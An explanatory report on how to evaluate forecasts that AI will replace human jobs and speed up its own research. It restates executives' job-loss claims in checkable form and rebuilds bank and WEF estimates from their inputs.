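# Forecasts of AI replacing human work and improving itself, and how to evaluate them

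## What the forecasts predict

Company heads, banks, economists, expert panels and independent forecasters publish dates and percentages for two possible effects of artificial intelligence (AI). AI could take over paid work, and it could take over the research that improves AI, which many writers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). Most of these forecasts concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code, and the "agents" that companies build from them. Agents can run software and work through the many steps of a job with little supervision.

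AI replacing human work and AI improving itself both happen in stages. AI may be able to do a task for years before any firm uses it that way, and an AI company may have AI do all its coding without producing better models much sooner. Two forecasters can give very different numbers and both be right if they are predicting different stages.

### From tasks to jobs to total employment

Economists usually study automation task by task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, describes the standard model. In this model, a firm must complete every task involved in making its product. A carmaker, for example, can't make up for missing brakes by doing more welding. For each task, the firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. When AI improves or its price falls, firms give more tasks to machines.

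AI may be able to do a task before anyone uses it for that task. Economists call the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up its *exposure*. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the usual measures of exposure leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast people adopt the technology. Only after a firm starts using AI for a task can it engage in *labour substitution*, which means using AI in place of workers it would otherwise have kept or hired. *Displacement* is narrower and means that workers leave their present positions because AI now does the work, though they may find other work. Total employment falls only if more jobs disappear than are created across the economy.

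An insurance claims handler might have ten tasks, of which AI can do six: reading the claim, checking the policy, asking for missing documents, entering data, working out the payment and drafting the letter. People still visit damaged property, talk to distressed claimants, bargain with repair firms and settle disputed cases. An industry with 100 handlers, each working 40 hours a week, would lose 60 of them only if all ten tasks took equal time, every insurer used AI for all six, nobody had to check the results, and the number of claims stayed the same. The table shows the effect of dropping these assumptions one after another, using illustrative numbers.

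| Change, on top of those in the rows above | Handlers still at work | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| None: all the assumptions hold | 40 | 60 |
| The six tasks took 16 of the 40 hours, not 24 | 60 | 40 |
| Checking AI's work takes 4 hours | 70 | 30 |
| Only insurers with half of the handlers use AI | 85 | 15 |
| Lower prices bring in 10% more claims | about 94 | about 6 |

Automating the same six tasks could eliminate more than 60 jobs. If the tasks took up 32 of the 40 hours, and every insurer handed them to AI without checks, 20 people could do the work of 100. The share of jobs lost can be higher or lower than the share of tasks that AI takes over.

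Rising demand makes up for automation more in some products than in others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that as households grow richer, they are likely to want more health care but do not necessarily buy more cars or fridges. New duties can also help, as when bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers. But some automation is what some economists call "so-so", meaning that the machine is barely better than the worker. Firms may still install it to cut costs, but productivity rises so little that displaced workers gain almost nothing.

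Employers can cut six jobs without dismissing anyone. If ten in a hundred handlers retire or leave each year, employers can hire only four replacements, and the loss falls on the people who would have got the other six jobs. The basic task models can forecast wages but not unemployment, so they can't show whether those people find other work. They assume full employment, which means that anyone who loses a task moves at once to other work, perhaps at lower pay.

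Pay can change even where the number of jobs does not. If AI takes over the tasks that need the least expertise, fewer people qualify for the remaining work and its pay tends to rise. If AI makes expert skill widely available, more people can do the job and the extra pay for that skill shrinks.

### From AI that assists researchers to AI that keeps improving itself

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

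Forecasters now use "RSI" for different stages on the way to that point, and sometimes for something else. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term in *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Lermen objects in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the phrase once meant something narrower. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, records a much looser use covering any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology in history.

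Two of the nine, in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, say these differences cause a lot of confusion. The vocabulary around the term also varies. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traced the terms across publications and found that most were never adopted by anyone but the writer who coined them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 technical papers and found that researchers use words such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

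It is safer to name the stage:

1. AI assists researchers. *Uplift* is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it.
2. AI does the coding, while people decide what to build and test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses *automated coder* for an AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company.
3. AI does the research, including the choice of what to try. Such a system is an *automated AI researcher*, though forecasters differ on the exact definition.
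4. Progress speeds up. The *acceleration factor* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period.
5. Progress keeps speeding up without further human input.

The step from coding to research is large. In Anthropic's division of the work, research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. The company said in 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still fell well short of them in choosing goals.

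The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits how much automated coding can accelerate research. If coding takes 60% of a research project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the other 40% still takes as long as before, so the project runs 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). If AI instead makes the coding ten times faster, the project runs about 2.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. For example, Anthropic reports that as AI produced more of the company's code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

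*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the case in which AI is enough to accelerate progress without growth in any outside input, such as human labour or the computing power for training. If AI tripled the speed of progress and then added nothing further, a year's worth of today's advances would take four months from then on. In a self-sustaining acceleration, that time would keep shrinking, to three months and then to two. Fully automating AI research may not be enough to bring this about, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, though according to the paper some writers have treated it as enough.

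Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for a more drastic event, in which years of advances happen in months or less. On their account, better software alone could cause such an explosion only if the acceleration sustained itself. But an acceleration could sustain itself and still be too mild to count as an explosion.

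### How to read a date and a probability

A forecast needs an event, a date and a probability, and it may also carry a condition. An early example is in a passage from Good's paper that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century. He made a separate, conditional claim that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge's own forecast lacked a probability. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but "surprised" could mean one chance in five or one in fifty.

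Many forecasters assign probabilities across a range of years and publish a summary. Suppose a forecaster gives automated AI research a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 25% by 2029, 50% by 2032, 75% by 2040 and 90% by 2060. Her *median* date is 2032, the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median is not necessarily the most likely year, and she still sees a 25% chance that the event comes after 2040 or never.

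An *interval* shows how spread out a forecast is. Half of her probability lies between the end of 2029 and the end of 2040, and 80% of it between the end of 2027 and the end of 2060. Another forecaster might have the same median but put 98% of his probability between 2030 and 2035. The difference matters to anyone whose plans depend on what happens before 2030, because she puts the chance of the event happening by then at 25% and he puts it at about 1%.

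A panel's median date is usually the middle one when each member gives a single date, so half the panel gave an earlier date and half a later one. It shows how opinion divides among the members, and there may not be anyone who gives that date a 50% probability.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research effort in three fields of AI. Fully automated research could accelerate if this value is above 1, but its progress would fade if the value is below 1. The central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, suggest acceleration, but the 90% interval for one field runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which allows either outcome.

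A *conditional forecast* applies only if some other stated thing happens. Suppose an economist sees a 50% chance that office employment falls by a tenth by 2035 if AI can do most office tasks by 2030, and a 5% chance if it cannot. For someone who accepts those figures and thinks the condition is 40% likely, the overall chance of the fall is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. Quoting the 50% without its condition more than doubles the forecast. Dates can also be conditional. Suppose a panel gives an event a 70% chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2045 if it does happen. The chance that it happens by 2045 is then half of 70%, or 35%.

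### Why forecasters treat the two subjects together

Many labour forecasts are conditional on fast progress in AI, even where the forecaster doesn't say so, and automated research is one possible source of such progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI begins to speed up AI research. A forecast of employment in 2030 would be quite different in each case. Speed also matters in one group of growth models that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, in which workers can keep a stable share of national income while automation spreads, as long as it does not spread too fast. The share collapses only on the assumption that AI can eventually do every job.

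Self-improvement could nevertheless have little effect on employment at first. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be easier to automate than most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that know their own workflows well. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so national employment figures would barely change if all of them lost their jobs. Anthropic does not expect recursive improvement alone to change industrial production or markets immediately, since more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

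Jobs could also disappear even if AI never improves itself. Firms take time to adopt what AI can already do, so employment could keep changing for years after AI progress stops. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities froze at their 2026 level, and writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of a company of 1,000. Anthropic, which sells the AI it is describing, gives no measurement to support that ratio.

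Someone who must decide how far to rely on a forecast of either kind can take these steps:

1. Restate the claim so that later events can show it to be true or false.
2. Find out how the forecaster arrived at the job-loss figure or the date, and test whether automated research would keep speeding up.
3. Compare the forecast with labour-market data, with the measured performance of AI systems and with the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research.
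4. Score earlier forecasts whose dates have passed.
5. Allow for what the forecaster stands to gain.
6. Combine the forecast with others that disagree with it.

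## Restate the claim so that it can be checked

A forecast is ready for checking when people who disagree about AI would still agree, once the deadline has passed, whether it came true. Few public statements about jobs meet that standard. To repair one, start from the speaker's own words, in a recording, a transcript or something the speaker wrote, because reporters and headline writers often change the part that matters. Then write down seven things:

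1. The event. AI becoming able to do a task, a firm no longer hiring for a job, and a worker losing one are three different events.
2. The population. Whose jobs, and in which country?
3. The quantity. How many jobs or what share of them, compared with what starting point?
4. The deadline, counted from the day the speaker made the statement.
5. The probability that the speaker gives it.
6. The conditions. What else has to happen, or not happen, for the forecast to apply?
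7. The resolution source, meaning the published data that will settle the matter.

The restatement should have "missing" wherever the speaker left a part out, because readers will soon credit even a sensible guess to the speaker. If the claim needs an extra number to be testable, the restatement should include one, labeled as an addition.

### Find the speaker's own words

The best-known forecast of job losses comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. After interviewing him, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030. These figures are Axios's paraphrase. The closest direct quotation from Amodei describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably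 meant the unemployment rate, which counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. Read literally, the quotation is already true, since about 40% of Americans aged 16 and over have no job, mostly because they are retired, studying, ill or looking after a family.

Amodei later confirmed the main claim in writing. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls predicting that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in one to five years. He adds that some readers missed the time range and thought he meant AI was already displacing workers. He agreed that it probably was not. Reason (2025) reported that he had also stood by the unemployment range in November 2025.

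Other people's versions differ from his in almost every part:

- The population grew. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, kept the half but left out "entry-level", so the claim now covered senior staff too.
- The quantity doubled. CNN (2025) titled a video clip with the claim that AI could wipe out "all" entry-level white-collar jobs.
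- The deadline blurred. A sceptical columnist at CNN (2025) gave it as "sometime soon".
- The probability rose. SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) has "could eliminate up to half" in the article under that title.

Opponents of a forecast are no more reliable as a source for what it claims. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang summed up Amodei's position as the belief that "everyone will lose their jobs".

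A February 2026 forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, changed even more in the retelling. He was talking to the *Financial Times* about people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. The Decoder, in *Microsoft AI CEO*, quotes him as predicting that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 at the latest. TechRadar reported that AI would be able to replace "white-collar job roles" rather than tasks, and TweakTown, in *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs within 18 months*, changed most tasks to all jobs. Fortune (2026) said law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck".

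These are much larger claims than the one Suleyman made. In the earlier insurance claims example, AI could do six of a handler's ten tasks, yet the industry might lose only about six jobs in a hundred. "Most tasks" is also ambiguous, because those six tasks could take up only 16 hours of a 40-hour week, or 40% of the work.

The date of a forecast can also get lost. The Irish Examiner, in *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*, kept the 18 months but placed the interview "earlier this year", so anyone who counts from the day of reading will give Suleyman extra time. Similarly, in November 2025 CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, reported Amodei's forecast as covering "the next five years", which moves the end from May to November 2030. It is best to keep the original deadline and record the later one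 beside it.

### Words that take the content out of a claim

A forecast that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 is compatible with every outcome, including one in which it eliminates none. The forecast becomes informative only when a probability replaces "could". Without one, readers supply very different probabilities themselves. An investor might take "could" to mean a 50% chance, while a lawyer might take it to mean any chance above zero.

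"Up to half" covers every figure from zero to 50%, so even a loss of 2% fits the forecast. The forecaster can be wrong only if the loss is worse than the warning, at more than half.

Atkinson (2025) cites a 2013 paper in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of elimination by new technologies. He presents it among warnings that AI will mean the end of employment as we know it. The phrase "at risk" doesn't specify a probability or a period, so we can't tell from it how many of those jobs should be gone by now. A house on a flood plain, for example, is at risk of flooding but may stay dry for 50 years.

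"Disrupted" can mean that a job disappears or that its duties change. Amodei uses "disrupted" and "displace" in the same essay as though they were interchangeable. If half of all entry-level jobs changed to checking AI's output and none disappeared, his forecast would be true with "disrupted" but false with "displace".

Retelling can also weaken a claim. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, gave an interview at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 27 June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A later Fortune article (2025) quotes him as saying that AI is "gonna replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." Carscoops reported that AI "could replace up to half" of them. Farley made a flat prediction, but with "could" and "up to" added, almost no outcome would prove it wrong.

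Imprecise words for probability are better than none. Fortune (2025) quotes an Anthropic researcher who thought the automation of white-collar work was "very likely" in two years and "almost overdetermined" in five. He gave no figure for how much of the work AI would take over, but "very likely" must mean well above 50%, and if little had been automated after five years, that would count against his forecast.

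### The executives' claims side by side

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is also said to have predicted large job losses. Rogelberg describes his remarks in June 2025 as warnings that entry-level roles were at serious risk, but the words she quotes, from a podcast with his brother, are milder. He said "A lot of jobs will go away", but added that people have always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not believe this would ever run out. He gave no number or date, and the quoted passage doesn't mention entry-level work.

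In February 2026, Altman suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*. That claim has a deadline and a quantity, but it can't be settled because there is no agreed way to measure intellectual capacity. On employment, he said that AI would disrupt current jobs, that superintelligence could at some point run a major company better than any executive, and that people "always find new and better things to do", but he did not say how many jobs would go. He and Amodei both softened their views in May 2026, though that does not change what they had predicted.

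Huang's forecast is similar to Altman's, although it sounds like the opposite. Speaking in Paris in June 2025, Huang expected that "some jobs will be obsolete, but many jobs are going to be created". Both men predicted that jobs would go and new work would appear, so the same outcome could prove both right. Huang also made a more definite claim, that companies hire more people "whenever" they become more productive. If he meant this strictly, a single company that grew more productive and cut its staff would refute it. A fairer test would be whether it holds for most companies.

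The proposed criteria below use US data, since Farley named the United States and Amodei was addressing its government.

| Claim | Deadline | Missing | Proposed resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Probability, definition of "entry-level", data source | The number of people in entry-level office jobs falls by half from May 2025, and the official unemployment rate reaches 10% |
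| Suleyman, February 2026: AI will fully automate most tasks in computer-based white-collar work | August 2027 | Probability, country, whether firms must be using the AI or it need only be able to do the tasks | In a survey of firms that employ the four professions he named, AI completes over half of the computer tasks on a fixed list, with no person doing any part |
| Altman, June 2025: many jobs will go away and people will find new things to do | None | Quantity, population, deadline, probability | By June 2030, employment in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI is down by 10%, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work has not fallen |
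| Farley, June 2025: AI will replace half of US white-collar workers | None | Deadline, probability, whether those replaced find other work | By June 2035, employment in managerial, professional and office occupations is half its June 2025 level |
| Huang, June 2025: some jobs will become obsolete, many will be created, and more productive companies hire more | None | Quantity, population, deadline, probability | From 2025 to 2030, companies whose output per worker grows faster than average also add more staff than average |

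This report added the dates and thresholds in the last three rows. If white-collar employment in 2035 is as high as it is today, the version of Farley's claim with a 2035 deadline will have failed, but Farley can fairly reply that he never gave a deadline. TechSpot noted that he did not elaborate, but still added a time frame to his forecast, "in the coming years". Suleyman and Amodei set their own deadlines, which they can miss.

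### One claim restated in full

A checkable version of Amodei's forecast is that, between 28 May 2025 and 28 May 2030, AI will cause the number of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States to fall by at least half and the US unemployment rate to reach at least 10%. The forecast doesn't include a probability. It is also unclear whether it assumes no intervention, because Amodei told CBS that he found it hard to imagine that jobs wouldn't be significantly affected "without intervention", but Axios reported the forecast without that condition.

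The part about jobs still needs a measure. Official US statistics have no category for entry-level jobs, so an evaluator has to choose a stand-in, such as office workers aged 22 to 27. There are then two reasonable ways to test whether half the jobs have gone. The evaluator can compare the number of people who hold such jobs in May 2030 with the number in May 2025, which fits the phrase "wipe out jobs". Or the evaluator can count how many people firms hire into such jobs in a year, which fits the process that Axios describes, in which companies first stop creating positions and stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI.

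Suppose that in 2025 firms hire 4 million people a year into entry-level office jobs, and that each person stays two and a half years before being promoted or leaving. About 10 million people then hold these jobs at any time (4 million × 2.5). Now suppose that AI halves hiring to 2 million a year. Firms also need fewer senior staff, so promotions slow and people stay in entry-level jobs for four years. Once these rates have settled, about 8 million people hold entry-level jobs (2 million × 4). The forecast has come true if it refers to annual hires, which fell by 50%, but has failed if it refers to the number of jobholders, which fell by 20%.

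Both criteria are fair, so an evaluator who waits until 2030 to choose between them can pick the one that gives the verdict they prefer. The evaluator has to choose now, ideally with the forecaster's agreement. Failing that, it's reasonable to keep both criteria and report both results.

The unemployment part should be judged separately, because it could be wrong even if the jobs part is right. The US labour force has about 170 million people, and a little over 4% of them were unemployed in May 2025. A 10% rate would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people, and a 20% rate would mean about 27 million more. If half of the 10 million jobs in the example vanished and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would reach only about 7%. The rate could reach 10% only if there were many more entry-level jobs than in the example or if AI eliminated other jobs too.

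Unemployment could also pass 10% for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed it above 14%. The criterion should therefore require some evidence that AI was the cause, for example that employment fell much further in occupations that use AI heavily than in others.

### When the speaker meant to warn

Amodei's defenders could reply that all this judges a warning as if it were a forecast. Axios reports that he spoke out to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. A warning can be justified even when the event is unlikely, as when someone sees a 10% chance of mass unemployment. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event, and it would be odd to count it as wrong for that.

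This point about warnings is fair, but it applies only partly to Amodei. In one sentence of his essay, he says that he both "warned" about the danger and "predicted" it. He explains there that he chose one to five years because he expected AI capable of most or all jobs in much less than five, and allowed extra time for companies to adopt it, which is how a forecaster reasons. CBS also reports that he believes his predictions will prove right more often than wrong, a standard that someone warning about 10% risks would not set for himself.

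Even a pure warning can be partly checked, starting with whether anyone acted on it. Amodei suggested retraining programmes and a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. If no government has done anything like this by 2030 and entry-level jobs still exist, prevention cannot be the reason they survived.

The reasons behind a warning can be checked sooner than the warning itself. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* reports Amodei's estimate that 60% of AI use was helping people with their work and 40% was doing the work for them. Amodei said the trend towards the second kind was driving some of the concern. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude, so anyone can follow that share from year to year. If it stops rising, one of the reasons for the warning will no longer hold, years before May 2030. If it keeps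 rising while hiring holds up, the doubtful part of the warning is the assumption that companies will use automation to employ fewer people.

Readers can also ask the speaker for a probability. Amodei may have put the chance of mass unemployment below 50%, but he must have thought it high enough to justify a public warning and a tax on his own company. If he stated that probability, even as a range, his warning could be scored alongside his other forecasts. Of many warnings he rated at 20%, about one in five should come true.

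## Find out how a job-loss figure was calculated

Forecasters mostly use one of four methods to estimate job losses. They multiply the share of work that AI could do by the share of that work they expect firms to hand over to it, work out how many workers a given amount of AI spending could replace, ask employers what they plan, or ask experts when AI will replace human work. Each method relies on at least one number that nobody has measured. A reader who finds that number can change it and see how the forecast changes.

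Some job-loss figures have no calculation behind them. J.P. Morgan Private Bank described a scenario, which it thought unlikely, in which AI would displace 5 to 10 million people in the US within one to three years. That is 3–6% of the workforce of 163 million, and the bank got those percentages by asking a language model.

### Exposure multiplied by adoption

Exposure scores start from a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually the US Department of Labor's. People or language models then judge each task. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

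A task can pass this test and still need a person for the other half of the time, so a forecaster has to add a rule that turns exposure into job losses. In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, assumed that AI would replace workers in occupations where it could do at least half of the work, and would at most assist them elsewhere. Under that rule, 7% of US jobs would be lost. The rule is crude because it counts every job as lost in an occupation where AI could do 51% of the work, but none where it could do 49%. *AI market power and diminishing labor share*, from the asset manager PIMCO, used the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and similarly estimated that 4–7% of the US labour market faces a high likelihood of displacement.

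Adoption is harder to estimate than exposure. Chase's *How AI can boost productivity and jump start growth* is unusually open about how it estimated adoption. The International Monetary Fund had classed about 30% of US jobs as vulnerable, and the bank assumed that firms would automate half of those over 20 years, or 15% of all jobs. Had it assumed a quarter, the loss would have been 7.5%. The bank also forecast a productivity gain of about 17.5%, roughly the gain when 85 people do the work of 100 (100 ÷ 85 = 1.18). The productivity forecast therefore follows from the job-loss assumption and isn't separate evidence for it.

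Rai reports in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk* that US workers use AI in about 6% of their working hours, although nearly two-thirds of tasks are theoretically exposed to it. Two forecasters with identical exposure scores could therefore produce job-loss figures that differ about tenfold, depending on how much of that gap they expect firms to close.

Goldman's current forecast is larger than its earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people in the United States, and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%. Goldman spreads the change over ten years. In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that AI would displace 6–7% of workers, within a range of 3–14%. The new figure is well within that range,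 so the increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the earlier estimate.

Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. The following rough calculation is not Goldman's own. If productivity rose by 15% and firms produced no more than today, they would need 13% fewer workers (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). Displacing only 9% means that firms turn about 70% of the labour they save into job cuts and use the rest to produce more. The earlier estimate of 6–7% implied about half. That share depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which exposure scores don't measure.

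Lichtenberg notes that Briggs first said the 15 million workers would be "reallocated to new positions", while his October note calls them displaced. The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) applies the 9% to staff "globally", but the article correctly says US workers.

Briggs expects the losses to come unevenly. The share of Americans working in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady when the economy was growing but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Across 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, a recession could bring several years' worth of job losses at once, and seeing few losses while the economy grows would be only weak evidence against Goldman's forecast.

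### Spending scenarios

In November 2026 JPMorgan Wealth Management published a scenario in which AI displaces about 24 million knowledge workers' jobs worldwide over five years. According to *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026), companies in this scenario spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s, and half of that replaces labour. Rai gives the other main input, which is that AI costs about half as much as the workers it replaces. A reader can rebuild the figure from these:

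1. Half of $2.4 trillion is $1.2 trillion.
2. Since AI costs half as much as workers, $1.2 trillion of AI does work that would have cost firms $2.4 trillion in pay.
3. Divided among 24 million jobs, $2.4 trillion is $100,000 per job.

The bank's other figures imply nearly the same average pay. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *The Price of Progress* puts $3.5 trillion at about 9% of the wages of all knowledge workers worldwide, so those wages total about $39 trillion. The 24 million jobs are 1.3% of the global knowledge workforce a year for five years, or 6.5% in total, so that workforce has about 370 million people. Their average pay is then about $105,000.

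A salary of $100,000 is high for a global average. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Jobs in the AI revolution* puts the average salary of the 71 million knowledge workers in the United States at $85,000. If pay grew by 3% a year, it would reach $100,000 in five or six years, so the figure is reasonable for Americans in the early 2030s. But an accountant in Manila or a programmer in Pune usually earns far less, and at lower salaries the same spending would replace more people. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

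| Input changed | JPMorgan's value | New value | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24 million |
| Share of AI spending that replaces labour | 50% | 25% | 12 million |
| Cost of AI compared with the workers | 50% | 80% | 15 million |
| Cost of AI compared with the workers | 50% | 25% | 48 million |
| Average pay | $100,000 (implied) | $85,000 | 28 million |
| Average pay | $100,000 (implied) | $50,000 | 48 million |

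The share of spending that replaces labour is the most uncertain input. A company that buys AI for its lawyers may cut staff, take on more cases or simply get better contracts, and it could spend the same amount on AI in each case. The spending total is also uncertain, because it comes from asking whether investments in AI can pay off. J.P. Morgan Private Bank estimates that the AI industry needs about $3 trillion a year in the early 2030s to break even on its data centres, and then considers whether businesses, consumers and governments could plausibly pay that much. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026) warns that neither the revenue AI needs nor the revenue it might get is assured. If AI companies earn less than investors hope, this method will produce a lower job-loss figure, even if cheap AI is replacing just as many people.

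JPMorgan presents the 24 million as an illustration. The Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* quotes the bank's view that "much of the AI adjustment could come through roles left unfilled rather than layoffs". The scenario is mainly about labour substitution, though the bank thinks AI is more likely to change jobs from within than to eliminate them.

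The US figure also assumes that two-thirds of the lost jobs would be in the United States. Americans would then lose 16 million jobs, affecting 23% of the country's 71 million knowledge workers, while the rest of the world would lose fewer than 3% of its own. If the losses instead matched the US share of the global knowledge workforce, about 19%, Americans would lose fewer than 5 million jobs. The two-thirds assumption therefore more than triples the US total. A share above 19% is plausible because American firms may well adopt AI faster, and they save more when they replace someone on a high salary.

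### The two banks' figures on the same basis

Goldman's figure of 15 million US workers over ten years works out to 1.5 million a year. JPMorgan's 16 million over five years works out to 3.2 million a year, which the bank rounds to 3 million. The annual figures differ partly because JPMorgan includes jobs that firms never fill, while Goldman's 9% leaves out the effect of slower hiring. Including that effect adds another 3%, or about 5 million people, and raises Goldman's figure to 2 million a year.

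Americans leave or lose roughly 60 million jobs in an ordinary year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and about 20 million of these are layoffs or dismissals. Goldman's 1.5 million equals 2.5% of all departures and 7.5% of layoffs and dismissals. JPMorgan's 3.2 million equals about 5% of all departures and 16% of layoffs and dismissals. On this comparison, neither forecast looks like a collapse of the labour market.

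But the comparison makes the losses look milder than they would be. When someone quits, the employer usually hires a replacement, but a job that AI has taken over does not reopen. Net job growth is a better guide to how much loss the economy can absorb. The United States adds about 2 million jobs in a good year, so losing 3 million a year to AI would turn that growth into a decline unless new kinds of work appeared faster than usual. JPMorgan itself compares the losses with past ones. The Free Press Journal reports that the pace would be more than four times that of manufacturing job losses in the 2000s and would approach that of the Great Recession, but for five years instead of two.

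### Employer surveys

The World Economic Forum (WEF) asks large employers how many people they expect to employ, and its latest survey covers more than 1,500 of them. ETV Bharat's *Data Entry Clerks, Administrative Assistants To See Max Job Losses* (2026) reports that they expect 217 million new jobs and the displacement of 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million. AI accounts for about 19 million of the new jobs and 18 million of the displaced ones, or 14% of all displacement. Business Today's *89 million net new jobs by 2032* gives the net gain from AI as 0.4 million jobs, which differs from the 1 million found by subtraction because the figures above are rounded.

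The World Economic Forum (WEF)'s *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, draws on a survey of chief executives and the heads of personnel, training and strategy at leading global employers. According to its chapter *Jobs outlook*, the WEF calculates a global total by combining the growth or decline that employers expect in each role with the International Labour Organization's data on employment around the world. For example, if there were 50 million cashiers and the surveyed firms expected to employ a fifth fewer, the WEF would count 10 million lost jobs.

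This assumes that other employers will behave like the ones in the survey. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) lists the largest gains as 12 million agricultural workers, 10 million construction workers and 8 million nurses. But few farm workers have an employer with a head of strategy, and in many countries most nurses work for the state. The WEF's totals also count only formal jobs, so they leave out much of the work in poorer countries.

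The figure for AI depends on a second step, in which the WEF divides the expected job changes among their causes. Business Today reports that only 24% of employers named growing working-age populations as a key trend, but that trend has the largest net effect in the WEF's model, at 11.2 million jobs. About 60% expected AI to affect their organisation's growth, yet its modelled net effect is almost zero. Employers may know roughly how many clerks they will need in five years, but it is much harder to estimate, even with a model, how many clerks will lose their jobs to AI rather than to online shopping or high interest rates.

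A net effect near zero can also hide large changes for individuals. Employers expect to have 22% fewer web developers and 16% fewer software testers. IT-Online reports that 44% of the roles most similar to a declining one are also declining, and that employers expect no role similar to cashier to grow.

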